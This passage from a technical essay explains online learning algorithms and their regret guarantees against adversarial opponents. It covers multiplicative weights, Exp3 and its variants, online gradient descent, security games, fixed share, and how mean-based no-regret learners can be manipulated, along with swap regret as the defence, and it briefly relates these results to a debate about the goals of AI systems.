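The learner can also do much better against a careless opponent. If it knows the best action's total loss, L*, in advance, it can choose a learning rate that keeps regret below √(2L* ln N) + ln N, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show. If the smuggler uses one lane so often that always inspecting it would miss only 100 loads in 10,000, the bound on regret falls from 107 to about 24. The learner rarely knows L* in advance, but it can instead adjust the rate to the losses seen so far, which only about doubles the bound's main term.

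### How much better an algorithm could do

Even a cleverer learner, with a plan or a theory of its opponent, could not guarantee much smaller regret. An opponent can toss a fair coin for each action in each round and assign a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every learner loses T/2 on average.

In hindsight, however, some action will have been lucky. Each action's total varies around T/2 with a standard deviation of √T/2, and the best of N such totals typically falls about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average when N is large. Multiplying these gives √(T ln N / 2), which is the bound that multiplicative weights achieves. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the ratio of the expected gap between the average and the best total to this bound tends to 1 as T and N grow. So no algorithm can guarantee a smaller bound of this form for all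 N and T, no matter what goals it has or how far ahead it looks.

With few actions, there is a little room to improve on multiplicative weights. In matching pennies, an opponent who guesses by coin toss forces an expected regret of about 40 over 10,000 rounds, while the bound for multiplicative weights, √(T ln N / 2), is about 59. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2017) found in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an opponent can push the algorithm's regret up to this bound in long games, even with two actions.

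In matching pennies, the opponent alternates between heads and tails for most of the game's T rounds, then guesses the same face for the last T^(3/4) rounds. With 10,000 rounds, it alternates for the first 9,000 and repeats the same guess for the last 1,000.

During the alternation, the learner slightly favours whichever face the opponent is about to guess, which adds about η/8 a round to its regret. During the repetition, it shifts gradually to the other face, which adds about (ln 2)/η in total. These are the two terms of the bound, and at the best learning rate they come to about 56 over the whole game. Follow the leader, with the tie-breaking rule that suits this opponent, loses all of the first 9,000 rounds and has a regret of about 4,500. Both learners adapt after every round, but multiplicative weights changes its probabilities only slightly, while follow the leader switches entirely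 from one face to the other.

### What the opponent may know

In each round, the proof uses only the learner's current probabilities and the losses the opponent then sets. It makes no assumption about where those losses come from, so the bound holds for every sequence of losses, including one chosen round by round by an opponent who has worked out the learner's current probabilities. Arora, Hazan and Kale stress this point and add that the events may be correlated in any way.

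The bound on M, the sum of the learner's expected losses, holds with certainty. The actual loss also depends on luck in the draws. An adaptive opponent can react to past draws, but it can't influence the next one. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss exceeds M by no more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). In the customs example, this is about 152 for δ = 0.01, so the team can be 99% sure that its actual regret over the 10,000 hours is below 260, or 0.026 an hour.

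All of this depends on hiding the draw until the opponent has committed to a move. An opponent who saw the draw first could put a loss of 1 on the chosen action every time, and the learner would do as badly as any deterministic one. An opponent who could predict the learner's random numbers could do the same. For example, a smuggler who obtains the seed of the program that generates them can calculate the customs team's lane for each hour. The algorithm can be public, but the random numbers have to stay secret until the team has used them.

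External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so the no-regret guarantee can mislead when the learner's choices change the opponent's later moves. Slivkins gives the example of a website whose users get used to a new layout and come to dislike the old one. The site can then no longer infer from the old layout's record how well it would have done by keeping that layout.

### Zero-sum games

Small regret puts a ceiling on the loss itself in every zero-sum game, not just in matching pennies. Let v be the minimax value. By definition, some mixed strategy loses at most v a round on average against anything the opponent does, so against the moves the opponent actually made it would have lost at most vT. A mixed strategy's expected loss is an average of the losses of single actions, so the best single action would have done at least as well. Therefore L* ≤ vT, and

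M/T ≤ v + √(ln N / (2T)).

Freund and Schapire derive a bound of this kind without assuming anything about the opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the value of the game is 1/2 if a draw counts as a loss of 1/2. After 10,000 rounds against any opponent, the learner's average expected loss is at most 0.507.

Computing a minimax strategy may be impractical because the game is too large or the player doesn't know the payoffs, and it may miss the chance to exploit a weak opponent. Multiplicative weights can handle unknown payoffs because it needs only the losses of its own actions as they come in. It also exploits weak opponents, because it competes with the best action against the particular opponent it faces, which may do much better than the value of the game, v. It only partly solves the problem of size, since the learner must keep a total for each of its own actions,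 but neither the algorithm nor the bound depends on the number of moves open to the opponent.

The algorithm can also be used to find a near-minimax strategy. Suppose the opponent always makes the most damaging move against the learner's current probabilities. The near-minimax strategy is the average of the learner's mixed strategies over the T rounds. No single move can do more damage to this average strategy than the opponent did on average per round, because the opponent chose the most damaging move every time. The average strategy therefore loses at most v plus the regret per round against any opponent. Freund and Schapire use this reasoning to give a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The learner finds the strategy without first solving the game or knowing that the game has a value.

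The bound on the miss rate can still be high. In the customs example, a smuggler who chooses among the ten lanes at random gets nine loads in ten past any team, so v is 0.9 and the guarantee is a miss rate of at most 0.911. One team cannot guarantee to catch more than a tenth of the loads, however cleverly it chooses lanes, but adding a second team would raise that limit. Outside zero-sum games, the regret bound still holds, but an opponent may be able to profit by steering the learner.

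### What the learner does without

The customs program stores only ten totals and a learning rate. Each hour it computes ten exponentials, divides each by their sum, draws one random number, and later adds ten losses to the totals. The amount of work is the same in the last hour as in the first.

The program doesn't record which lanes the team inspected, so its past choices don't affect its future probabilities. It also doesn't keep the order of the smuggler's moves or estimate what he wants or will do next. It doesn't account for how today's choice might affect tomorrow's losses. Seldin uses roughly this last point to distinguish online learning, the field this algorithm belongs to, from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, actions change the situation the learner will face later, so the learner has to plan. In online learning, the only difficulty is uncertainty, because a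 learner that knew every action's outcome could easily choose the best one.

People still have to list the lanes, decide what counts as a loss, and arrange for the team to learn where the smuggler went. The last requirement is the easiest to relax, since a variant called Exp3 needs only the loss of the action it took, though its regret is higher. But nobody has to foresee how the smuggler will choose his lanes. He may use a secret pattern, hire a mathematician, or change his method every week in response to the inspections. Even if he also has unlimited computing power and a copy of the program, the team's expected regret cannot exceed 107.

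Freund, Schapire and the others were writing about prediction and games, so applying their results to the dispute over what goals an AI system must have is a further step. The results contradict the premise that a system can deal with moves nobody listed in advance only by steering toward an outcome. They hold even when a capable opponent searches for the learner's weaknesses and nobody can list the opponent's moves. The learner copes because it receives each move only as a set of losses, and because its random draw keeps the opponent from aiming at its next action. If one mix of lanes starts to fail, the learner doesn't look for another way to stop the smuggling, and in this respect it resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's thermostat more than their beaver.

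One counterexample refutes a claim that something is the *only* way, but it leaves open a narrower premise, that steering may be necessary when the best response is not among the learner's options, as happened to the shop with five prices. If the smuggler digs a tunnel under the border, every lane has a loss of 1 in every hour, so the learner's regret stops growing even though every load gets through. Finding the tunnel may require steering, but that need doesn't follow merely from the opponent being clever, adaptive and well informed.

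## Learning from partial feedback, over continuous choices and against drift

The customs team's regret bound of 107 depends on the team finding out every hour which lane the smuggler used. A real team that searches lane 3 and finds nothing would usually know only that the load went through another lane. This is the bandit version of the game, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays.

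### Estimating losses the learner didn't see

Running multiplicative weights on the observed losses alone would mislead the learner, because an action it rarely takes would build up a small total however bad it was. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, correct for this by dividing each observed result by the probability of the action taken. In terms of losses, their algorithm, Exp3, uses the estimate

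ℓ̂ₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i)/pₜ(i) if the learner took action i, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the team searches lane 3 with probability 0.2 in an hour when the smuggler uses lane 7. The estimated loss of lane 3 is 1/0.2 = 5 if the team searches it and 0 if not. The estimate averages 0.2 × 5 = 1, lane 3's actual loss. The probability cancels in the same way for every action. Exp3 adds the estimates to its running totals and otherwise works like multiplicative weights.

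The proof in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) can be put in terms of the sum of the weights, as before. Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, because an estimate can be far larger than 1. But e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for any x ≥ 0, and ln(1 + y) ≤ y, so

ln(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −η Σᵢ pₜ(i) ℓ̂ₜ(i) + (η²/2) Σᵢ pₜ(i) ℓ̂ₜ(i)².

Only the action taken, aₜ, has a nonzero estimate. The first sum is therefore the loss the learner observed, and the second is at most 1/pₜ(aₜ). Since the learner takes action i with probability pₜ(i), the average of 1/pₜ(aₜ) is Σᵢ pₜ(i) × 1/pₜ(i) = N. The sum of the weights still can't fall below the weight of any single action k, and k's estimated total equals its real total on average. If M is the learner's expected total loss and L(k) is the expected total loss of action k, then

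M − L(k) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηNT/2.

With η = √(2 ln N / (TN)), the right-hand side is √(2TN ln N).

For ten lanes and 10,000 hours, this bound is about 679, or 0.068 an hour. Because of the missing information, it is 2√N times the full-information bound, or a little over six times as large. With a million lanes, the full-information bound was 263, but the Exp3 bound exceeds 10,000 and so guarantees nothing.

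A cleverer algorithm could not avoid most of this penalty. Auer and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee expected regret below √(NT)/20, or below T/20 if that is smaller. With a million lanes and 10,000 hours, the limit is 500, already more than the full-information bound. In their proof, a coin toss sets each action's loss to 0 or 1, and one action has slightly better odds than the rest. A learner with many actions can't try most of them often enough to notice such a small advantage. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that changing how the learner turns totals into probabilities can remove the √(ln N) from the upper bound, but the √N has to stay.

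More information would help here, though foresight doesn't. A system that could buy cameras for the other lanes would escape the limit, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to think of steps like buying equipment. People can also provide the cameras. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a setting where taking an action also reveals the losses of its neighbours. The regret then grows roughly like √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of actions in which no two are neighbours. If ten lanes stand in a row and a team can see into the lanes on either side, α is five instead of ten.

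### Opponents who react to the draws

The Exp3 bound compares the learner's average loss over possible runs with the average loss of an action fixed in advance. Regret, as defined earlier, compares the learner with whichever action did best in the actual run. The difference doesn't matter against an oblivious opponent, because the same action is best in every run. But an adaptive opponent can make the best action depend on the learner's random draws.

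Suppose there are two lanes, and the smuggler watches which one the team searches in the first hour, then uses the other for good. If the team keeps choosing by coin toss, it misses half the loads. Over many runs, each lane is the right one half the time, so always searching the same lane, named in advance, would also miss half on average. The team therefore has no expected regret compared with either lane named in advance. Yet in every run, searching one of the two lanes throughout would have caught everything after the first hour.

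Multiplicative weights with full information avoids this problem because its bound holds for every sequence of losses, including the one in the actual run. The Exp3 proof averages over the loss estimates, which can vary greatly. If the learner takes an action that had probability 0.001 and incurs a loss of 1, the estimated loss is 1,000. Auer and colleagues calculate that, ignoring the effect of N, the regret of Exp3 in a particular run might be as large as T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T.

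*Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) tightens one part of the Exp3 analysis by replacing the squared estimate in the second sum with ℓ̂ₜ(i)²/(1 + ηℓ̂ₜ(i)). A single unlikely draw can then add at most 1 to that part of the bound, rather than an unlimited amount. The estimated totals of the actions can still be far off.

Auer and colleagues deal with the variation by using a modified algorithm, Exp3.P. It adds a bonus to each action's estimated payoff, with larger bonuses for actions the learner rarely takes, so it tends to overestimate the payoffs of neglected actions. It also chooses uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds. With Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's settings, the customs team would search a random lane in about 5% of hours, even after it had learned which lanes to ignore.

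Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, removes those random searches with an algorithm called Exp3-IX, which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore". It divides the observed loss by pₜ(i) + γ instead of pₜ(i), where γ is a small constant. This makes the estimates slightly too low, but none can exceed 1/γ. In the customs example, γ might be 0.0034, which cuts the estimate of 1,000 to about 230. One bad result is then less likely to make the learner abandon a rarely chosen action, so it still tries that action occasionally.

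Both variants have bounds on the regret of the actual run. For the customs team, with 99% confidence, the bound is about 4,280 for Exp3.P and 2,350 for Exp3-IX. The Exp3-IX bound averages 0.24 an hour, compared with 0.026 with full information. Over a million hours, it would fall to 0.024 an hour. So with partial feedback, the guarantee still holds against an opponent who reacts to every draw, but a team needs about a hundred times as many rounds to get a similar bound per round.

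As with multiplicative weights, the learner doesn't need to know the game's payoffs. Auer and colleagues show that it also doesn't need to see the other players' moves or know how many players there are. It needs only the number of its own actions, the range of possible payoffs, and its own result in each round. In a zero-sum game, its average expected payoff still approaches at least the value of the game.

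### Choosing amounts instead of actions

A park service can divide its patrol time among three sites in infinitely many ways. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) gives an algorithm for such choices, now known as online gradient descent. Zinkevich was motivated by farms and factories that have to decide what to produce before they know what it will be worth.

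In each round the learner picks a point xₜ from a set S, and the opponent picks a loss function fₜ. The learner incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ) and then sees the whole function. S and the loss functions must be *convex*. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it, as with a bowl. Kakade stresses in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent* that nothing is assumed about how the losses arise, so an opponent may choose them.

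The learner finds the gradient gₜ of the latest cost at xₜ, which points in the direction where the cost rises most steeply. It then steps in the opposite direction, from xₜ to xₜ − ηgₜ. If that point is outside S, the learner moves to the nearest point in S.

Suppose the service gives site i a share xᵢ of its patrol time, and an attack there causes a loss of (1 − xᵢ)², so the first hours of patrol at a site help more than later ones. The service starts with a third of its time at each site and uses η = 0.1. After an attack on site 1, the step raises that site's share from 0.333 to 0.467. The shares now add up to 1.133, so the service takes 0.044 from each, leaving 0.422, 0.289 and 0.289. If the next attack is on site 2, the shares become about 0.375, 0.384 and 0.242.

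The bound on regret depends on two numbers. Let D be the greatest distance between two points of S, and let G be the greatest length of any gradient. Take any fixed point u in S as the comparator. Moving to the nearest point of S never takes the learner further from u, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − ηgₜ − u‖² = ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2ηgₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Because fₜ is convex, its value at u is at least what a straight line with slope gₜ through the current point would give. This means that fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(xₜ − u). Combining the two inequalities gives

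fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

When the learner adds this up over T rounds, the squared distances cancel except for the first and last, so

Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With η = D/(G√T), the two terms are equal and the bound is DG√T. The argument resembles the one for multiplicative weights, with squared distance to u in place of the sum of the weights. When the learner does worse than u in a round, it moves closer to u, apart from a small error, and the squared distance can't fall below zero.

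In the patrol example, D is √2 and G is 2, so regret over 10,000 nights is at most about 283, or 0.028 a night. The bound would be the same with a thousand sites, because D and G would not change. If poachers attack the three sites 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the best fixed split is about 61%, 35% and 3%, with an average cost of 0.387, compared with 0.5 for putting every patrol at the most frequently attacked site. The service approaches the best split without estimating how often the poachers attack each site.

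*Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) extends Zinkevich's gradient method to a learner that sees only the loss at the point it chose, not the gradient.

### Attackers who watch the patrols

The split of 61%, 35% and 3% is best against the attacks that happened, but poachers who saw it would probably go to the third site. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem. In each round, a defender sets the probability of guarding each target, and an attacker sees those probabilities and picks the target that suits him best. Agencies including the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service already used algorithms for a single round of this game, but those algorithms require the defender to know what the attacker wants.

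Balcan and colleagues compare the defender with the best fixed mixed strategy, taking into account how each attacker would have responded to that strategy. This standard is harder to meet than external regret, which would hold the attacked targets fixed. It also rules out online gradient descent, because the defender's loss is neither convex nor continuous. The loss jumps if guarding one site slightly more makes the attacker switch to a far more valuable one.

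The solution assumes that every attacker belongs to one of k known types. Each type has a favourite target under any given mixed strategy, so the defender can divide the possible strategies into regions within which no type changes its target. Inside a region, the defender's total payoff varies linearly with the guarding probabilities, so some corner of the region is at least nearly as good as any other point in it. The defender can therefore run an ordinary no-regret algorithm on the corners. There are exponentially many corners, but regret depends on their number only through its logarithm. With n targets, regret grows like √(Tn²k ln(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack.

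If the defender sees only which target was attacked, it must estimate how common each attacker type is. In each block of rounds, it tries k carefully chosen mixed strategies at random times and observes the responses. Regret then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. The proof also requires the order of attackers to be fixed in advance, whereas with full feedback an adversary may choose the next attacker in response to the defender's past play.

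The need to list the attacker types is a more serious limitation. Balcan and colleagues describe a game with three targets in which an attack on the middle one does no harm. The defender chooses the probability of guarding the first target rather than the third. Each attacker goes for the harmless target only if that probability lies in a certain interval. The next attacker's interval is one half of the current one, chosen by coin toss. The defender has at best an even chance of picking the right half, so it loses at least half the rounds on average. A fixed probability inside the last interval would have sent every attacker to the harmless target, so the defender's regret is at least T/2.

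This result somewhat weakens the claim that a bounded learner can do without foreseeing its opponent. A defender that counts only the attacks that happened still needs no list of attackers. To do well against attackers' reactions, it needs some limit on what they might want, which people have to supply in this model. But the impossibility proof covers every algorithm, including one with open-ended goals, so persistence alone doesn't make up for the missing list. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that an attacker who thinks ahead may choose a worse target now to mislead the defender's algorithm.

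Computation is a separate obstacle, because keeping a total for every corner takes exponential time. In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Chen, Ji and Han (2026) propose a more efficient method, in which the defender adds random noise to its record of past attackers and uses an optimisation program to find the best strategy against that altered record.

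### Opponents who change

Low regret is a weak guarantee when every fixed action performs poorly. Suppose the smuggler uses each of the ten lanes in turn for 1,000 hours, starting with lane 1 and then lane 2. Always searching the same lane would miss 9,000 of the 10,000 loads, and searching at random would miss the same number on average. With full information, multiplicative weights guarantees at most about 9,107 misses on average. When the smuggler first switches lanes, lane 1 has carried 1,000 more loads than lane 2, so the team keeps searching lane 1 for most of the next 1,000 hours.

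A better comparator for this smuggler is a sequence of lanes that may switch up to K times. With K = 9, the best such sequence misses nothing. The team could in principle treat every possible sequence as a separate action, but there are about 10^40 of them. The *fixed-share* update, introduced by Herbster and Warmuth, gets nearly the same guarantee with ten weights. After the usual update, the learner takes a small fraction α of every weight and divides the total equally among all the actions:

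wᵢ ← (1 − α) wᵢ exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) + (α/N) Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−ηℓₜ(j)).

No action's share of the total weight can then fall below α/N, however badly it has done, so an action that becomes good again can recover quickly.

The earlier proof needs only one change. Sharing moves weight between actions without altering the sum, so the upper limit on the sum still holds. For the lower limit, follow the weight that passes along the comparator's sequence. At least a fraction 1 − α of it remains in each round without a switch, and at least α/N of it passes to the new action at each switch. If L is the total loss of the comparator, then

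M − L ≤ [ln N + K ln(N/α) + T ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8.

With α = 0.001 and the best η, about 0.28, this bound on the customs team's misses is about 690, down from 9,107. The learning rate is more than six times higher than before, and within about 30 hours of each change, the team is searching the new lane more than half the time.

The regret bound rises with the number of switches, K. If the team adjusts α and η to match, raising K from 9 to 99 gives a bound of about 0.2 an hour, and raising it to 999 gives about 0.53. No algorithm can eliminate this regret altogether, because a comparator that may switch every hour would beat even a smuggler who chooses by coin toss.

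Learning is much harder when drift and partial feedback are combined. Exp3.S, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, adds a form of weight sharing to Exp3. For a smuggler who changes lanes nine times in 10,000 hours, its bound on expected regret is about 9,000, or 0.9 an hour, which is no better than searching at random. With nine changes in a million hours, the bound falls to about 0.11 an hour. Both figures require tuning the algorithm to a limit on the number of changes, set in advance. Without that limit, the bound grows in proportion to the number of changes instead of its square root. Neu's version, Exp3-SIX, has a bound that holds with high probability, but at 99% confidence it also guarantees nothing useful over 10,000 hours.

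Fixed share reacts to a change only after it happens, so it would lose some loads each time the smuggler moved. A person who noticed that he moves to the next lane every 1,000 hours could be waiting for him. The learner could do the same if its list of options included the strategy "search the next lane every 1,000 hours". Another variant from Auer and colleagues, Exp4, chooses among whole strategies like this instead of single actions. With a million strategies for ten lanes, the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse has a regret bound of about 1,660 over 10,000 hours, even if the team sees only the lane it searches. The list can include a great many guesses about how the smuggler behaves, but somebody still has to think of the right one.

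## Can an opponent steer a no-regret learner?

The smuggler and the customs team play a zero-sum game, so the smuggler can profit only by hurting the team. In other games, an opponent may earn more by first steering the learner into a pattern of play and then exploiting that pattern than by attacking in every round.

A *leader* is an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm and plans its moves to profit from it. Its profit is usually measured against the *Stackelberg value*, the most a leader can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the other player best responds. This is at least what the leader would earn in any *Nash equilibrium*, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

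*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get about the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy in every round. One action is then best for the learner on average, and the learner would build up regret if it often took another. If two actions tie, the leader can adjust its mixed strategy slightly to make the one the leader prefers strictly better for the learner. A learner is *manipulable* if, in some game, a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

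### Building up a record and then spending it

Hartline works through a game that Deng and colleagues devised. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

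Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability p. If p is below 1/2, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the best response is Right, and the leader averages 2 − 4p, which is negative. Above about 0.91, the best response is Left, and the leader gets 0. At exactly 1/2, the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and the leader averages 0 if the learner picks Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

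The leader wants to play Down against Right, but a learner that expects Down plays Mid. So the leader first gives Mid a very low total payoff. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500.

| After round | Total of Left | Total of Mid | Total of Right | Learner's next choice |
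| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but its total doesn't reach Right's until the very end. The learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the leader collects 2 in each. The leader's total is 900, or 0.9 a round. This average approaches 1 as 0.1 is replaced with smaller numbers.

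The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses 50 in the next 50 rounds, and earns nothing after that. Its total of 0 equals that of the best single action, so its regret is zero. It also averages 0 in the Stackelberg outcome, so the manipulation hasn't hurt it by that standard. But it could have earned 500 by playing Mid throughout the second half.

Multiplicative weights is also vulnerable, although it shifts its probabilities gradually. With the best learning rate for the length of the game, the same plan earns the leader about 0.57 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.89 per round over a million. All *mean-based* learners share this weakness. They rarely take an action whose total payoff is far behind the best. In a game of T rounds, if an action's total trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based learner takes it with probability at most γ, for some γ that tends to zero as T grows. The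 usual versions of Exp3 and following the noisy leader are also mean-based.

The leader can plan all its moves before the first round, without reacting to the learner. The regret bound still holds, but it doesn't limit the leader's profit. Deng and colleagues point out that a mean-based learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on its running totals, so the leader can treat those totals as a state that its own moves change. The customs program was simple because it didn't record the order of the smuggler's moves, but that same simplification hurts the learner here, because 500 rounds of Up followed by 500 of Down leave the same totals as the two moves shuffled together.

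The leader has to know the learner's payoffs to plan this way. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that, against some mean-based learners, even finding a strategy that earns nearly the Stackelberg value can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the leader's actions. The paper shows that an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number in a large class of games. Keeping its payoffs secret may therefore protect a learner for a while, but much less if the opponent can simulate it accurately.

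### Selling to a learner

A learner can lose far more than in the Up and Down game. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item in every round. The buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round, and only the buyer sees it. The buyer learns which bid to make by keeping a separate record for each value.

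The seller can exploit this. Suppose, for example, that the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer in 60% of rounds and 1 in the other 40%. The seller's best fixed price is 0.5, which always sells and leaves the buyer an average gain of 0.2. A price of 1 would sell in only 40% of rounds.

The seller instead spreads ten options over 10,000 rounds, opening a new one every 1,000 rounds. Under each option, the item is free for the first 500 rounds and then costs 1 for the rest of the game. The buyer picks whichever option has the best record for the current value.

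- When the item is worth 0.5, the first option builds up a good record during the free rounds and then loses 0.5 each time. Its record stays positive until about round 1,000, when the second option opens and the buyer moves to it. The buyer pays 1 in half of these rounds and nothing in the other half, so it pays 0.5 on average, which is all the item is worth.
- When the item is worth 1, the first option's record never falls, because paying 1 for something worth 1 is neither a gain nor a loss. No later option overtakes it. The buyer stays with the first option and pays 1 in 95% of these rounds.

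The seller's average revenue is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68, out of an average value of 0.7. More options with shorter free periods would bring revenue closer to 0.7, if the game were long enough for the buyer to respond to each. The buyer keeps 0.02 a round instead of 0.2, yet has almost no regret, because no single option would have earned it more at either value.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can take nearly all the value from any mean-based buyer in this way. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how often the buyer values the item highly. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers whose values come from the same distribution. If the buyers are mean-based, the seller can take all the value even without knowing their exact algorithms.

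These buyers could exist. Braverman and colleagues cite a study which found that advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning. But the auction is odd because it depends on getting the buyer to bid more than the item is worth. In an ordinary first-price or second-price auction, bidding above one's value never helps. If a mean-based buyer rules out such bids, the seller's best plan is to charge winners their own bids and lower the minimum price over time. The seller can still earn more than with the best fixed price, but generally can't capture the item's full value. A person who removes these bids from the buyer's options therefore gives it some protection.

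"Selling to a No-Regret Buyer" also describes a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price in every round. So the buyer's weakness comes from using a mean-based algorithm, not from low regret alone or the lack of a long-term plan.

### Where steering gains nothing

A leader gains nothing by steering a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. The leader gains only what the learner loses, and low regret keeps the learner's average loss from rising much above the minimax value, which equals the Stackelberg value in these games.

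In the Up and Down game, the learner can earn 0 in ways that give the leader very different payoffs, because the leader's payoff is not the negative of the learner's.

Manipulation also requires the learner to have at least three actions. Suppose it has only two, A and B. If its regret is low, it would have gained little by always playing A, which changes only the rounds where it played B, and little by always playing B, which changes only the rounds where it played A. Swapping the two actions in every round would therefore also have gained little, so the leader has no consistent mistake to exploit. With more actions, the learner needs a stronger guarantee than low regret to rule out such mistakes.

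### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each action with some fixed alternative every time it was played. In the Up and Down game, the learner played Right 450 times, each time against Down. It would have gained 450 more by playing Mid in those rounds, so its swap regret is 450, even though its external regret is 0.

Hartline gives an intuition for why this standard is stricter. A learner that changes its action has reacted to something, and low swap regret requires it to make full use of the information revealed by that change. The learner that moves from Left to Right has reacted to the leader playing Down, so it should also recognize that Mid is better still. Unlike policy regret, though, swap regret holds the leader's moves fixed.

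Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The new learner runs one copy of the original algorithm for each of the N actions.

1. Copy i proposes a mixed strategy, giving action j the probability qₜ(i, j).
2. The learner finds probabilities pₜ that satisfy pₜ(j) = Σᵢ pₜ(i) qₜ(i, j) for every j.
3. It draws its action from pₜ.
4. It gives copy i the losses of all the actions, multiplied by pₜ(i).

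The second step chooses pₜ so that drawing an action directly from pₜ gives the same probabilities as drawing a copy from pₜ and following its proposal. Such a pₜ always exists. For example, if there are two actions, and the copy for Left proposes Left with probability 0.8 while the copy for Right proposes it with probability 0.4, the learner plays Left with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

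The proof takes only a few lines. Let f(i) be the action that would replace i. If Rᵢ bounds the regret of copy i on its own reduced losses, then

Σₜ pₜ(i) Σⱼ qₜ(i, j) ℓₜ(j) ≤ Σₜ pₜ(i) ℓₜ(f(i)) + Rᵢ.

Add this up over all the copies. By the second step, the left-hand side becomes Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) ℓₜ(j), which is the learner's expected total loss M. So

M ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) ℓₜ(f(i)) + Σᵢ Rᵢ.

The double sum is the loss the learner would have incurred after the replacements. The learner's expected swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' regret bounds.

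If the copies use multiplicative weights, this sum is at most (N ln N)/η + ηT/8. The second term is no larger than for a single copy, because copy i's losses never exceed pₜ(i), and the squares of these probabilities sum to at most 1 in each round. The best learning rate gives a bound of √(TN ln N / 2). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 339, compared with 107 for external regret.

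In the Up and Down game, the copy for Left still starts to favour Right soon after the leader switches to Down. But the copy for Right has had little influence until then, so it has little record. Mid gains 1 in each Down round, and the copy for Right soon proposes Mid. The leader now gets −2 a round instead of 2, and having given Mid a bad record no longer helps it.

The learner does this by keeping N² running totals for N actions (100 for ten actions) and doing some algebra in each round. It has no information about the leader's goals, or even about whether there is a leader. It can defeat the leader's plan without planning ahead, even though the leader had to plan hundreds of rounds ahead.

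### Why the leader's advantage disappears

The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For the rounds in which the learner played b, let α be the leader's mix of moves. If swap regret is zero, b is a best response to α, since otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing b with another action in those rounds. The leader could therefore have committed to α from the start and earned at least as much per round as it did in this group, so its average in the group is at most the Stackelberg value. The same bound holds for every group, and hence for the whole game.

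If the learner has a little swap regret, b may be slightly worse than the best response. Hartline shows that the leader's average then exceeds the Stackelberg value by at most C times the swap regret per round, where C depends on the game and is 2 in the Up and Down game. The mean-based learner had a swap regret of 0.45 a round, and the leader's profit against it was 0.9, the most the bound allows.

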